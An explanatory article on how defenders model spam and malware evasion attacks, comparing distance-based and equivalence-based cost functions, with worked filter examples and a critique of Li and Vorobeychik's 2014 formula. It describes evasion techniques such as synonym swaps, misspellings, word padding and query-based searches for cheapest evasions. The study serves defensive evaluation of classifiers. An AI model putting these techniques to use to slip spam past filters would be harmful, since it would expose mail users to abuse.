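# Distance-Based and Equivalence-Based Cost Functions for Evasion Attacks on Classifiers

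## What does an evasion adversary do, and why must a defender put a cost on its changes?

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained classifier gives it the label they want. The usual example is a spammer who rewrites an email until a filter lets it through. To estimate how often this will work, the people who run the filter need some idea of which rewrites the spammer would accept, since changing a message too much can make it no longer worth sending. A cost function quantifies the attacker's loss from sending one message in place of another.

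Spammers were evading filters before researchers began to model evasion. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) report in *Adversarial Classification* that simple statistical filters worked well until spammers began padding their emails with innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Filter designers adapted, and the spammers switched to other tricks. Operators can keep retraining on new examples, but Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, called this a weak solution because evasion is quick and someone has to label many new emails each time. The alternative is to predict how attackers will respond to a filter before deploying it.

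### Classifiers, features and errors

A binary classifier is a function g that gives every input one of two labels, here malicious (+1) or benign (−1). A learning algorithm fits g to a training set, a collection of emails that already have the correct labels.

The classifier works on a list of numbers computed from the email, its feature vector x = (x_1, ..., x_n). Spam filters typically use binary "bag-of-words" features (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*). Each x_i is 1 if a particular word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not, so the features don't record word order or repetition.

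A linear classifier gives each feature a weight w_i and adds up the weights of the features that are present to get a score, w·x. It classifies an email as malicious if the score is above 0 and as benign otherwise. (Some writers use a threshold T instead of 0.) Suppose a filter has a vocabulary of four words: "pills" with weight 3, "cheap" with weight 2, and "meeting" and "report" with weight −2 each. An email that contains only "cheap" and "pills" from this vocabulary scores 5, so the filter blocks it. Real filters have the same form but are larger. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, using almost 290,000 features extracted from them.

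A spam filter makes a false positive when it blocks a legitimate email and a false negative when it lets a spam email through. Lowering the filter's threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek set their thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of the legitimate email in the test set. They admit this rate sounds high and attribute it partly to inconsistent labelling by the volunteers. Evasion attacks add false negatives but leave a given filter's false positives unchanged, because senders of legitimate mail do not change their behaviour in these models.

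### Why getting past the filter is not enough

An attacker who cared only about the label would have an easy task. In the four-word example, an email with none of the words scores exactly 0 and passes, but it sells nothing. Dalvi and colleagues likewise note that a spammer will not change an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. Spam's margins leave little room for edits that put buyers off. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of spam* (2008) quotes research in which almost 350 million messages, sent over 26 days, produced 28 sales, or about one for every 12.5 million emails.

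The defender also needs to account for the attacker's losses in order to predict how a filter will perform under attack. If changes were assumed to cost nothing, every spammer could send whatever passes, so the predicted false negative rate of almost any filter would be 100% and the prediction would be useless for choosing between filters. If the defender instead assumed that any change was too costly for every spammer, the prediction would be the ordinary test error, as if there were no adversary. Every useful estimate lies between these extremes, at a point that depends on the cost function.

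Li and Vorobeychik measure loss from the ideal instance, written x^A, which is the feature vector the attacker would send if there were no classifier. The defender can't ask spammers what they would ideally send, and so infers it from the training data. Each malicious email is treated as an expression of its sender's "revealed preferences", an economist's term for wants inferred from choices. The defender also treats each of these emails as a separate attacker with its own ideal, so a training set with a thousand spam emails represents a thousand attackers.

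This reading is convenient but open to doubt. It fits best if the spammers wrote the training messages without trying to evade a filter. Spam collected while filters were running may contain the padding and broken-up words that Dalvi and colleagues describe, in which case the defender mistakes altered messages for the ones the spammers would have preferred to send.

### The attacker's problem and the two budgets

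Given an ideal instance, the attacker looks for the cheapest substitute that passes:

minimise c(x', x^A) over all x' such that g(x') = −1.

Here x' is the vector the attacker sends and c is the cost function. The minimal evasion cost of the email (Lowd and Meek call it the minimal adversarial cost) is the lowest value of c in this problem. It is 0 if the ideal instance already passes.

The four-word filter has sixteen possible vectors, and eight of them score 0 or less. Only one of those eight keeps the word "pills". It drops "cheap" and adds both "meeting" and "report", for a score of 3 − 4 = −1. Suppose this version costs the spammer 3, because it is less appealing and reads oddly, and every version without the product's name costs at least 8. The minimal evasion cost is then 3. Lowd and Meek expect that in real spam, too, removing the product's name should cost more than removing most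 other words.

One limit on the attacker's search is the cost budget B_c, the highest cost at which the attacker still finds evasion worthwhile. With a budget of 5, the spammer in the example sends the altered email and it passes the filter. With a budget of 2, no version within budget passes, and Li and Vorobeychik assume that the attacker then sends the ideal instance unchanged, which the filter blocks. Dalvi and colleagues use a similar rule, in which the adversary alters an email only if the lowest-cost disguise costs less than the adversary gains from fooling the classifier. A budget of this kind sets a strict cutoff. If B_c is 5, an evasion that costs 5 counts as a complete success and one that costs 5.1 never happens, although evasion may in reality become less worthwhile gradually as its cost rises.

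The query budget B_q is the number of times the attacker may test an input against the classifier. Spammers do not usually have a copy of the filter, but they can send messages to a test account behind it and see which ones arrive, as in the scenario that Lowd and Meek simulated. Li and Vorobeychik treat each query as costly because it can mean sending an actual batch of emails. The number of queries needed depends heavily on the method. In Lowd and Meek's simulations, the median ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker tried. More than half the time, the attacker found an email whose cost was at most 17% above the true minimum. These figures exclude the runs (16.3% against one filter and 27.6% against the other) in which the attacker never found a feature whose change flipped the label. Recent query-based attacks need fewer queries, typically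 under 1,000 according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

Some models drop the query budget. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) assume that the attacker knows the classifier completely, which security researchers call a white-box setting. This assumption is pessimistic because an attacker with full knowledge and enough computing time finds the lowest-cost evasion whenever one exists, while an attacker with few queries may miss it and give up on an email that a better search could have gotten past the classifier.

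Real attackers may not optimise so carefully. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing page detector, in which researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images. The minimisation problem is therefore better read as describing what a capable attacker could do than what most attackers do. Defenders have good reason to plan for the capable attacker, since a filter that withstands the best attack within the cost limit also withstands the clumsier ones.

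### The order of play

The defender moves first and chooses a classifier g using the training data. Each attacker then responds to that classifier independently. It searches within the query budget for the lowest-cost substitute that passes the classifier, and uses the ideal instance if the substitute it finds exceeds the cost budget. Game theorists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. To measure the classifier's performance, the defender takes a new set of labelled emails, replaces every malicious one with its attacker's response, leaves the benign ones unchanged, and counts the classifier's mistakes.

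The share of mistakes on the altered set is the adversarial test error. If the test set has m emails and x'(x) stands for the attacker's response to g when the ideal instance is x, then

adversarial test error = (1/m) × [number of benign x with g(x) = +1, plus number of malicious x with g(x'(x)) = −1].

For attackers who know the classifier, the second count is the number of malicious emails whose minimal evasion cost is at most B_c.

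The adversarial test error can depend heavily on the cost function, as an invented example shows. A test set holds 100 legitimate and 100 spam emails. The filter blocks 6 of the legitimate emails and misses 4 of the spam, so the ordinary test error is 10 out of 200, or 5%. Under one cost function, 20 of the 96 blocked spam emails have an evasion within budget, so the adversarial test error is 30 out of 200, or 15%. Another cost function assigns lower costs to the same edits. With the same filter, emails and budget, 60 of the 96 then have an evasion within budget, and the adversarial test error is 70 out of 200, or 35%.

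If one cost function never gives a change a higher cost than another does, the minimal evasion costs under it cannot be higher either. With the budget fixed and the attackers fully informed, switching to that function can therefore only raise the adversarial test error or leave it unchanged, though the size of any increase may be uncertain.

### Vectors and real emails

So far the attacker has been choosing vectors, but a spammer sends emails. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains real objects such as emails, programs or PDF files, from the feature space, which contains the vectors that a classifier works on. A feature mapping turns each object into its vector, and it usually cannot be inverted. Several objects may share one vector, and some vectors may not correspond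 to any object.

Software is the harder case. An attacker who wants a malicious app to have a certain feature must insert code that produces it, and that code may also add other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. The altered app must still do its harmful work, look plausible to a human analyst, and survive routine clean-up such as the removal of dead code. Attackers can overcome these obstacles. The same researchers built an attack that evaded a leading Android malware classifier and its hardened version, producing each altered app in minutes.

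In bag-of-words spam filtering, an attacker can always turn a set of words into an email, if only by listing them, but the email may not make sense. A readable advertisement for cheap pills and a scrambled version of it have identical vectors, so any cost function on vectors gives them the same cost, although only the readable one would attract buyers. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that letting an attacker query arbitrary vectors and compute their costs is an idealisation. The cost function therefore has to stand in for everything an edit does to the real message, using only the vectors.

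### An assumption on the defender's side

The defender does not observe the attacker's costs. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) assume that the defender knows how the adversary will respond, and say that researchers typically meet this assumption by modelling the adversary's behaviour. A defender who sets the costs too high will report too low an error and may deploy a weak filter. If the costs are set too low, the defender will see evasions that no spammer would bother with, and may accept more blocked legitimate mail to stop them. The first mistake has many precedents in the wider field. According to NIST, researchers have a history of publishing defences that they tested against relatively weak adversaries and that stronger attacks then broke.

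Two kinds of cost function are the main candidates for the spam problem. A distance-based cost function adds up the changes to individual features, so every word the attacker inserts or removes increases the total. An equivalence-based cost function, which Li and Vorobeychik introduced in 2014, assigns little or no cost to exchanging one feature for another that serves the same purpose, such as a synonym. Since the reported error depends on the choice, a defender needs to know which function better reflects attackers' real constraints and how much protection is lost if the choice is wrong.

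## How does a distance-based cost function work?

The usual starting point for a distance-based cost is the linear cost function that Lowd and Meek defined in 2005, in which each feature has its own price:

c(x', x^A) = Σ_i a_i |x'_i − x^A_i|.

The weight a_i is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The sum is a weighted l1 distance. With binary features, |x'_i − x^A_i| is 1 if the attacker added or removed word i and 0 otherwise, so the cost is the total weight of the added and removed words.

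The weights reflect how much each change hurts the attacker compared with the others, so the product's name would have a high weight. Lowd and Meek require every weight to be above zero, so every change adds to the cost. They also study the case where every weight is 1, which they call a uniform cost. This cost equals the number of changed words, so it suits a spammer who wants to add or disguise as few words as possible.

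Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, also allow weights of zero and infinity. A zero weight means the attacker does not care about the feature, and an infinite weight means the attacker must leave it unchanged. They suggest a large weight for a "payload URL", the link the spam is meant to deliver.

In this formula, the cost of one change does not depend on what else the attacker changes, and adding a word costs the same as removing it. Dalvi and colleagues had avoided the second restriction a year earlier. In their model, the cost W_i(x_i, x'_i) depends on both the old and the new value of the feature, so adding a word can cost more or less than removing it. The total cost is still the sum of the costs of the individual changes.

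### A five-word filter

Suppose a filter gives "money" a weight of 3, "free" a weight of 2, "cash" and "gratis" a weight of 0, and "meeting" a weight of −2. As before, it blocks any email that scores above 0. A spammer's ideal email contains "money" and "free", so it scores 5. With unit costs, the main options are these:

| Edit | Score | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | Blocked |
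| Delete "free" | 3 | 1 | Blocked |
| Add "meeting" | 3 | 1 | Blocked |
| Delete "money" | 2 | 1 | Blocked |
| Delete "money", add "meeting" | 0 | 2 | Passes |
| Delete "money" and "free" | 0 | 2 | Passes |
| Replace "money" with "cash" and "free" with "gratis" | 0 | 4 | Passes |

No single change is enough, so the minimal evasion cost is 2. The defender counts this email as caught if the spammer's cost budget is 1, and as a false negative if the budget is 2.

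Unequal weights can change whether the spammer can evade the classifier within a given budget. An email that contains "money" scores at least 1 regardless of the spammer's other changes, so the spammer must delete the word to get past the classifier. If deleting "money" has a weight of 4 and every other change still has a weight of 1, the minimal evasion cost rises from 2 to 5, and a budget of 2 is no longer enough.

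### Other measures of distance

Nelson and colleagues treat the weighted l1 distance as one member of a family, the weighted l_p costs:

c(x', x^A) = (Σ_i a_i |x'_i − x^A_i|^p)^(1/p).

The choice of p matters when features can change by different amounts, as the brightness of a pixel can. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, describe which edits each distance favours. An l0 cost counts the changed features and ignores the size of each change, so it favours changing a few features, possibly by a lot. An l1 cost also favours changing few features, but it depends on the size of the changes. An l2 cost favours small changes to more features. The l∞ cost is the largest single change, so it favours tiny changes to all features.

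Most of these differences disappear in a bag-of-words filter. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that on binary features the l1 and l2 distances reduce to l0. An edit that changes k words has an l1 cost of k and an l2 cost of √k, so both rank edits in the same order, and a defender who switches between them only has to convert the budget. The l∞ cost is 1 for every edit, so it can't distinguish between them. A quadratic cost, which adds up the squared changes, also equals the number of changed words.

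Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, mainly used a cost that grows exponentially:

c(x', x^A) = exp(λ √(1 + Σ_i (x'_i − x^A_i)²)).

The parameter λ sets how sensitive the attacker is to cost. The formula gives e^λ rather than 0 when nothing changes, but this constant does not affect which edit is best. For an attacker with a fixed budget, the curve would again only rescale the number of changed words. Its shape matters in their model because the attacker has no budget and instead minimises the email's score plus the cost, weighing a more innocent appearance against further edits.

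In the five-word example, a spammer with λ = 1 would delete "money" and "free" and add "meeting", which lowers the score to −2. With λ = 1.2, the best trade-off is to delete only "money". That leaves a score of 2, which the filter blocks, so in the model the spammer then sends the original email. Li and colleagues report similar results in experiments that used l1 and quadratic costs instead.

### Finding the cheapest evasion

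Much of the appeal of a distance is that the defender has little to specify. With unit weights, the defender needs only the list of features and doesn't have to judge what any word means. Separate weights would be more realistic but are hard to set for hundreds of thousands of features. Lowd and Meek used unit costs in their spam experiment, although their formula would have allowed a higher weight for the product's name.

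A cost that is a sum over separate changes is also easy to minimise. If an attacker knows a linear filter's weights and each word changed adds one unit to the cost, the attacker can minimise the total by making the changes that lower the score most first, stopping when the email passes. Lowd and Meek computed the true minimal evasion costs in their experiment this way.

The task is harder when changes have different costs, because a change that greatly lowers the score may cost too much to be worth making. Dalvi and colleagues showed that finding the lowest-cost set of changes is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. It resembles the knapsack problem of choosing items with different values and weights. Their solution rounds the scores to whole numbers and goes through the features one at a time, recording the lowest-cost way to reduce the score by each possible amount using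 the features considered so far. This took around 500 milliseconds per email when the cost of a word depended on its length.

An attacker who can only query the filter must search without seeing its weights. Lowd and Meek first solved this search problem for linear classifiers whose features can take any real value. The attacker needs to change only the feature with the highest ratio |w_i|/a_i, because changing it lowers the score most per unit of cost. If the email's score is s above the threshold, the minimal evasion cost is s × min_i (a_i/|w_i|). The attacker estimates the weights by changing one feature at a time until the label flips, and then changes the best feature just enough to evade the filter.

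Li and Vorobeychik (2018) call this an exact algorithm. The original theorem guarantees a cost within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, and the attacker can make ε as small as desired, so the difference is slight. The assumption about features is a bigger limitation. In the five-word filter with unit costs, the method would lower "money" by 5/3, from 1 to −2/3, but an email can't contain a negative amount of a word.

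For binary features, the search starts from a legitimate email that passes the filter. Each word on which it differs from the ideal spam counts as a change. The attacker undoes unnecessary changes, then tries to replace any two remaining changes with one new one, and repeats both steps until neither helps. Lowd and Meek prove that the result has at most twice the minimum cost. If an evasion existed with fewer than half as many changes, its most effective change would lower the score by more than the result's two least effective changes combined, so the search would have made that swap instead of stopping.

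This proof requires equal weights. Replacing two changes with one always lowers the total cost when every change has the same weight, but it may not when the new change has a high weight. Lowd and Meek therefore state the factor of 2 only for uniform costs. Li and Vorobeychik describe it as holding for weighted l1 distances in general, which the original theorem does not support. Under uniform costs, the search did better in practice than the guarantee, and the worst evasion it found against the Hotmail filters had 1.5 times the minimum cost.

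Nelson and colleagues extended the results for real-valued features from linear classifiers to any classifier whose malicious or benign region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. For example, a detector that flags everything outside a sphere meets this condition.

When the malicious region is the convex one, Nelson and colleagues' method uses the fact that the points within l1 cost C of the ideal instance form a diamond. Each corner of the diamond differs from the ideal instance in a single feature, so with D features there are 2D corners. If the classifier blocks all of them, convexity implies that it blocks everything inside the diamond, so no evasion costs less than C. If any corner passes, there is an evasion at cost C. The attacker can close in on the minimal evasion cost by testing the corners, adjusting C and testing again.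 With 1,000 features and nine rounds, this takes at most 18,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version. With an l2 distance, the points within cost C form a ball, which has no corners, and they show that the number of queries can then grow exponentially with the number of features.

These search methods matter to defenders because a simulated attack that misses evasions within the attacker's budget underestimates the adversarial test error. If an email's minimal evasion cost is 6 and the budget is 10, a search guaranteed only to come within a factor of 2 of the minimum might return an evasion with a cost of 12, and the defender would wrongly count the email as caught. For a bag-of-words filter, the results for continuous features do not apply, and the factor-of-2 guarantee holds only for unit costs.

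### Why large weights make a filter fragile

Distance-based costs also give a simple condition for when a linear filter is safe. One unit of cost can lower the score by at most M, the largest value of |w_i|/a_i. An attacker with budget B_c can therefore lower it by at most B_c × M, and the filter blocks every version of the email that the attacker can afford if

w·x^A > B_c × M.

In the five-word filter with unit costs, M is 3. A budget of 1 can lower the score by at most 3, from 5 to 2, which is why no single change worked. Another filter might reach the same score of 5 from five suspicious words with a weight of 1 each. If its other weights are all between -1 and 1, any evasion needs at least five changes. The second filter is harder to evade because it spreads the evidence over more words. Shrinking all the weights by the same proportion would not make evasion harder, since the email's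 score would shrink with them.

Regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large weights during training so that the classifier does not fit noise in the training data, can also raise the cost of evasion under a distance-based cost function. The distance determines which quantity the defender should penalise. For unit l1 costs, it is the largest weight. For l2 costs, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for l∞ costs, it is the sum of their absolute values.

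Lowd and Meek found a pattern of this kind in their Hotmail experiment, where they trained one linear filter with naive Bayes and another with maximum entropy. The median number of words changed to evade the naive Bayes filter was between 23 and 34, depending on the word list, but only 10 to 12 for the maximum entropy filter. They attribute the difference to the maximum entropy filter having more high weights. Kantchelian and colleagues similarly see evasion through very small changes as a hint that a model may have too little regularisation.

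### The price of a synonym

A distance measures the spammer's loss poorly when words have synonyms. Replacing "money" with "cash" keeps the offer the same but changes two features, because one word disappears and another appears. With unit weights the swap costs 2, the same as replacing "money" with "meeting", which damages the sales pitch. Replacing "money" and "free" with "cash" and "gratis" costs 4, even though the offer is still the same and the new email gets past the classifier. A defender who assumes unit costs and a budget of 1 records this email as caught, although the spammer could get it through with almost no damage to the pitch.

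No choice of weights can make swapping "money" for "cash" cost less than deleting "money". The swap costs a_money + a_cash, which is never less than a_money, the cost of the deletion. Weights that bring the swap's cost close to zero therefore do the same for the deletion, even though deletion is much worse for the spammer because it removes part of the offer. Zero weights and other l_p distances have the same problem, because the swap always changes one more feature than the deletion does. An equivalence-based cost function avoids this problem by treating the two words as members of one class.

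Researchers knew well before 2014 that spammers could use synonyms. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues tested three kinds of spammer. Two could only add words, one at a cost of 1 per word and the other at a cost of 0.1 per character. The third could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, at a cost of 1 per replacement. For the third spammer, they treated each position in an email as a feature and the word in that position as the feature's value. Replacing a word then changes one feature instead of two, so the cost function no longer counts the replacement twice.

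Getting a spam email through was worth 20 to the spammer, which allowed 20 synonym replacements per email. These replacements raised the number of spam emails that an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed from 94 to 408, out of 481, in the setting where blocking a legitimate email was ten times as bad as missing a spam one. Adding words instead got all 481 through.

Dalvi and colleagues had already modelled synonym swaps and assigned them a cost, so the equivalence-based cost that Li and Vorobeychik describe as novel was only partly new. However, Dalvi and colleagues gave a synonym the same cost as an unrelated added word, and they never let one spammer choose between the two kinds of edit. Li and Vorobeychik's 2014 proposal put both edits into a single cost function for binary features and gave the swap a lower cost.

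## How does an equivalence-based cost function work?

Equivalence-based cost functions model attackers who can achieve nearly the same thing with different features. Li and Vorobeychik call this "feature cross-substitution." In spam, it usually means misspelling a word or replacing it with a synonym.

A spammer might type a zero in place of the "o" in "money", or write "claerance" instead of "clearance". People can still read the word, but to a bag-of-words filter the new spelling is either a different word or one missing from its vocabulary. Spammers were using stray punctuation in much the same way by 2004.

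Replacing a suspicious word with a synonym hides it without making the email look odd, whereas padding leaves the word in place. In 2007, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues proposed this synonym attack in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*. It targets filters that judge an email by how often its words appeared in earlier spam and legitimate mail. These filters ignore meaning, so two synonyms can have very different spam probabilities if spammers have used one much more than the other. The researchers tried the attack on the filters SpamAssassin and DSPAM and on Google's Gmail.

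A spammer who writes to many people can't see each person's filter. Bayler (2007), in *Penetrating Bayesian spam filters using redundancy in natural language*, notes that the attack therefore works only if different users' filters assign similar spam probabilities to similar words. Otherwise, a replacement word with a low spam probability in one filter might have a high one in another. This condition determines whether a swap helps the spammer, but it doesn't affect the cost that the function assigns to the swap.

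One reviewer of the 2014 paper worried that the idea might apply only to text. Li and Vorobeychik replied that many Unix commands also have substitutes. A user can view a text file with `less`, `more` or `cat`, and can copy a file with `cp file1 file2` or `cat file1 > file2`. If a detector learns to flag scripts that contain `cp`, an attacker can switch to `cat`. The two copy commands are closer equivalents than synonyms in spam, because they produce the same copy, while two synonyms rarely have exactly the same effect on a reader.

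### The 2014 formula

Li and Vorobeychik define the cost as

c(x', x^A) = Σ_i min_{j ∈ F_i : x^A_j ⊕ x'_j = 1} a_i |x'_j − x^A_i|.

As before, a_i is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. F_i is the equivalence class of feature i, which contains i and every feature the attacker can use in its place. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which is 1 when two binary values differ and 0 when they are the same. The condition under the minimum therefore limits j to members of the class that the attacker has added or removed.

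This formula compares the old value of feature i with the new value of each changed feature in its class and takes the smallest difference, so the term is 0 if one of those features now has the value that feature i had in the ideal instance. A distance instead compares the old and new values of the same feature.

Suppose the words in the five-word example form the classes {money, cash} and {free, gratis}, "meeting" is in a class of its own, and every a_i is 1. The ideal email contains "money" and "free". If the spammer replaces "money" with "cash", the values of both words in the first class change. For i = money, the old value is 1 and the new value of "cash" is 1, so the term is 0. For i = cash, the old value is 0 and the new value of "money" is 0, so this term is also 0, and the total cost of the swap is 0.

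Deleting "money" without adding "cash" still costs 1, because "money" is the only changed feature in the class and its value goes from 1 to 0.

The main options for this spammer now look like this:

| Edit | Score | Distance-based cost | Equivalence-based cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "money" and "free" | 0 | 2 | 2 | Passes |
| Delete "money", add "meeting" | 0 | 2 | 2 | Passes |
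| Replace "money" with "cash" | 2 | 2 | 0 | Blocked |
| Replace "money" with "cash", add "meeting" | 0 | 3 | 1 | Passes |
| Replace "money" with "cash" and "free" with "gratis" | 0 | 4 | 0 | Passes |

The last edit in the table had the highest cost under the distance, and it now has the lowest cost of any edit that gets past the classifier. The minimal evasion cost falls from 2 to 0, so the defender has to count this email as a false negative whatever the spammer's cost budget is. The formula also gives a swap a lower cost than a deletion, which no choice of weights in a distance could do.

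The calculation depends on having "cash" and "gratis" in the vector, even though the filter gives both a weight of 0. If the defender drops them from the vocabulary because they don't help to identify spam, the new email appears to have lost "money" and "free" and gained nothing. Its cost would then be 2, although the email still makes the same offer. The cost function may therefore need a longer word list than the filter does.

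### Problems with the printed formula

The formula behaves sensibly for one-for-one swaps but has some problems with other edits. The calculations below apply the 2014 formula to such edits and are not Li and Vorobeychik's own.

If the attacker changes nothing in a class, no j satisfies the condition and the minimum is over an empty set. Such a minimum is usually defined as infinity, which would make the cost infinite whenever a class is left unchanged. The formula works only if an empty minimum counts as 0. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) remark that the equivalence-based cost reduces to the l1 cost when every class has a single member. This supports using 0, because the two costs match only if unchanged features add nothing.

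Even with this correction, the formula can give a higher cost than the distance does. Suppose the ideal email contains both "money" and "cash", and the spammer deletes "money". The distance is 1, but the formula gives 2. The term for "money" is 1, and the term for the unchanged word "cash" is also 1, because the only changed feature available for comparison is "money", which is now 0.

With unit weights, the cost of the changes within one class follows a simple rule:

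- If the attacker both adds and removes members, the cost is 0.
- If the attacker only adds members, the cost is the number of members that were absent from the ideal email.
- If the attacker only removes members, the cost is the number of members that were present in the ideal email.

Under the rule for additions, if a class contains ten spellings of "invoice" and the ideal email contains none of them, adding "invoice" once has a cost of 10, compared with 1 under the distance. A defender who used the formula as printed could therefore conclude that the cost of padding an email with innocent words was too high, although padding is one of the oldest ways to evade a spam filter.

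The rule for mixed changes has the opposite problem: it can set the cost too low. If "money" belongs to a class with three synonyms, replacing it with all three at once has a cost of 0. The spammer needed only one of them to keep the offer intact, so the other two are extra changes that the formula doesn't count.

The printed formula sometimes exceeds the distance, so the guarantee that a lower cost function cannot reduce the adversarial test error does not cover switching between the distance-based and equivalence-based costs. Li and Vorobeychik found lower attack costs in their simulations on Enron emails, but this experimental result does not follow from the formula.

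### A cleaner version

A different definition keeps the idea and avoids these problems. Let S(x^A) be the set of vectors that the attacker can reach from the ideal instance by swapping words within classes, including the ideal instance itself. The cost is the distance from x' to the nearest vector in this set:

c(x', x^A) = min_{z ∈ S(x^A)} Σ_i a_i |x'_i − z_i|.

The attacker makes all the useful zero-cost swaps, and the cost is the ordinary distance for the remaining changes. Since x^A is itself in the set, this cost is at most the distance from x^A to x', so the guarantee about the adversarial test error applies.

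If all members of a class have the same weight, the cost is easy to calculate. A swap does not change how many members of the class an email contains, whereas adding or deleting a word changes the number by one. If n_C(x) is the number of words from class C in email x, and a_C is the weight they share, then

c(x', x^A) = Σ_C a_C |n_C(x') − n_C(x^A)|.

For the class {money, cash} with unit weights, the three cost functions compare as follows:

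| Ideal email contains | Sent email contains | Distance | 2014 formula | Cleaner version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "money" | "cash" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "money" | neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | "cash" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| neither | "cash" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| both | neither | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cleaner version matches the 2014 formula on the swap and the distance on everything else. It gives the same costs as the 2014 formula for all five edits in the running example.

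It has a weakness when the members of a class have different weights. Suppose deleting "money" costs 4 and deleting "cash" costs 1. The spammer could swap "money" for "cash" at zero cost and then delete "cash", so removing the word from the email would cost only 1. The 2014 formula gives the more reasonable answer of 4. The simplest fix is to give all members of a class the same weight. This also makes sense if the words are interchangeable, because deleting any of them removes the same part of the offer.

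A defender may doubt that swaps are completely free. A misspelling can make an offer look less trustworthy, and a rarer synonym may be harder to understand. The cleaner version can include a price s for each swap. Within a class, the number of swaps is the smaller of the number of words added and the number removed, so

c(x', x^A) = Σ_C (a_C |n_C(x') − n_C(x^A)| + s × number of swaps in C).

Setting s to 0 makes swaps free. If s is 2a_C, a swap costs as much as a separate deletion and addition, so the cost function is again the weighted l1 distance. The two kinds of cost function are therefore the ends of a range, and the defender can choose a value of s between them.

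Whether the equivalence classes change the minimal evasion cost can depend on s, the cost of a swap. In the running example, setting s to 0.5 lowers the minimal evasion cost to 1, half of what it is under the distance. Setting s to 1 leaves it at 2, because swapping both words then costs as much as deleting both. Dalvi and colleagues had set the cost of a synonym swap to 1.

### Different emails at zero cost

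In mathematics, a metric is a function that behaves like ordinary distance. It is positive for any two different points and has the same value in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the total distance through a third.

With free swaps and shared weights, the cleaner version has all of these properties except the first, since an email with "money" and an otherwise identical one with "cash" are different vectors with zero cost between them. It is therefore a pseudometric. The 2014 formula is not even a pseudometric, because adding "cash" to an email that contains neither word costs 2, but removing it costs 1.

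Because some changes cost nothing, an attacker may have more than one lowest-cost evasion. If "funds" were another synonym for "money" that the filter ignored, the spammer would have two emails that pass at no cost. The adversarial test error is the same whichever one the spammer sends. But the choice matters to a defender who wants to add the predicted email to the training data, because the theory behind Li and colleagues' retraining method assumes that each attacker has a single response.

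Free swaps also conflict with two assumptions in Li and colleagues' main attack model. The first is that the cost is 0 only if the attacker changes nothing, and the second is that it increases with the l2 distance from the original email. A free swap violates both, because it changes two features at no cost, while a deletion changes only one and costs more. A small cost per swap would satisfy the first assumption but not the second. Li and colleagues also tested their method with an equivalence-based cost, so these assumptions limit what their theory covers but don't prevent the method from being used.

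### Similar words do not always form classes

An equivalence class in the strict sense requires transitivity, which means that if one word is interchangeable with a second, and the second with a third, then the first must be interchangeable with the third. Each word then belongs to exactly one class.

Similarity in spelling does not meet this requirement. In their main experiments, Li and Vorobeychik formed classes by allowing up to two letters of a word to change, and they also tested three and four. "Cash" and "cost" differ in two letters, and "cost" and "post" differ in one, but "cash" and "post" differ in three. The words within two letters of "cash" are therefore better described as its neighbourhood, which can overlap with another word's neighbourhood without being the same.

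Synonyms have a similar problem because many words have more than one meaning. "Complimentary" can mean "free" or "flattering", but replacing it with "flattering" in "complimentary samples" would change the meaning. Similarly, the Unix command "cat" can replace "less" for viewing a file and "cp" for copying one, although "less" and "cp" are normally used for different tasks.

A defender can turn neighbourhoods into true equivalence classes by grouping all words linked by a series of small changes. This can join unrelated words, as in a word-ladder puzzle, where one word becomes another by changing a letter at a time. "Cash" and "post" would belong to the same class, so the function would assign zero cost to replacing one with the other, even though the replacement would ruin the spammer's offer. Allowing more letters to change at each step makes such links more common, especially between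 short words.

The 2014 formula does not need chaining, because it uses a separate set F_i for each feature. The cleaner version chains words if it allows repeated free swaps. The defender can prevent this by allowing a free swap only when the added word is in the removed word's own neighbourhood. With unit weights, the cost is then the number of changed words minus twice the largest number of removed words that can each be paired with a different added word. Finding that largest number is a standard matching problem, which computers can solve quickly.

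Under this rule, replacing "cash" with "cost" has a cost of 0, as does replacing "cost" with "post", but replacing "cash" with "post" has a cost of 2. This violates the triangle inequality, so the cost is no longer a pseudometric. The violation matters little for predicting evasion, because the attacker measures every cost from the same ideal instance and never adds up the costs of successive moves. It is a bigger problem for merging similar words into one feature before training, which requires each word to belong to a single class.

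Adding a fixed cost for each swap would also discourage long chains. If each swap cost 0.5, going from "cash" to "post" through "cost" would cost 1, and longer chains would cost more. Neither method solves the more basic problem that "cash" and "cost" are close in spelling but not in meaning. Li and Vorobeychik agreed in their reply to reviewers that the definition of the classes should account for substitutions that make spam less effective.

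### Searching for the cheapest evasion

To simulate an attacker who can make swaps, Li and Vorobeychik created FindBooleanIMAC by adapting Lowd and Meek's search algorithm for binary features. The original algorithm starts from a legitimate email and undoes or combines changes. It doesn't suit equivalence-based costs because it can break up free swaps. Suppose the current email has "cash" where the ideal email has "money". The original algorithm counts two changes and would remove "cash" if the email still got past the classifier without it. This lowers the distance from 2 to 1 but raises the equivalence-based cost from 0 to 1.

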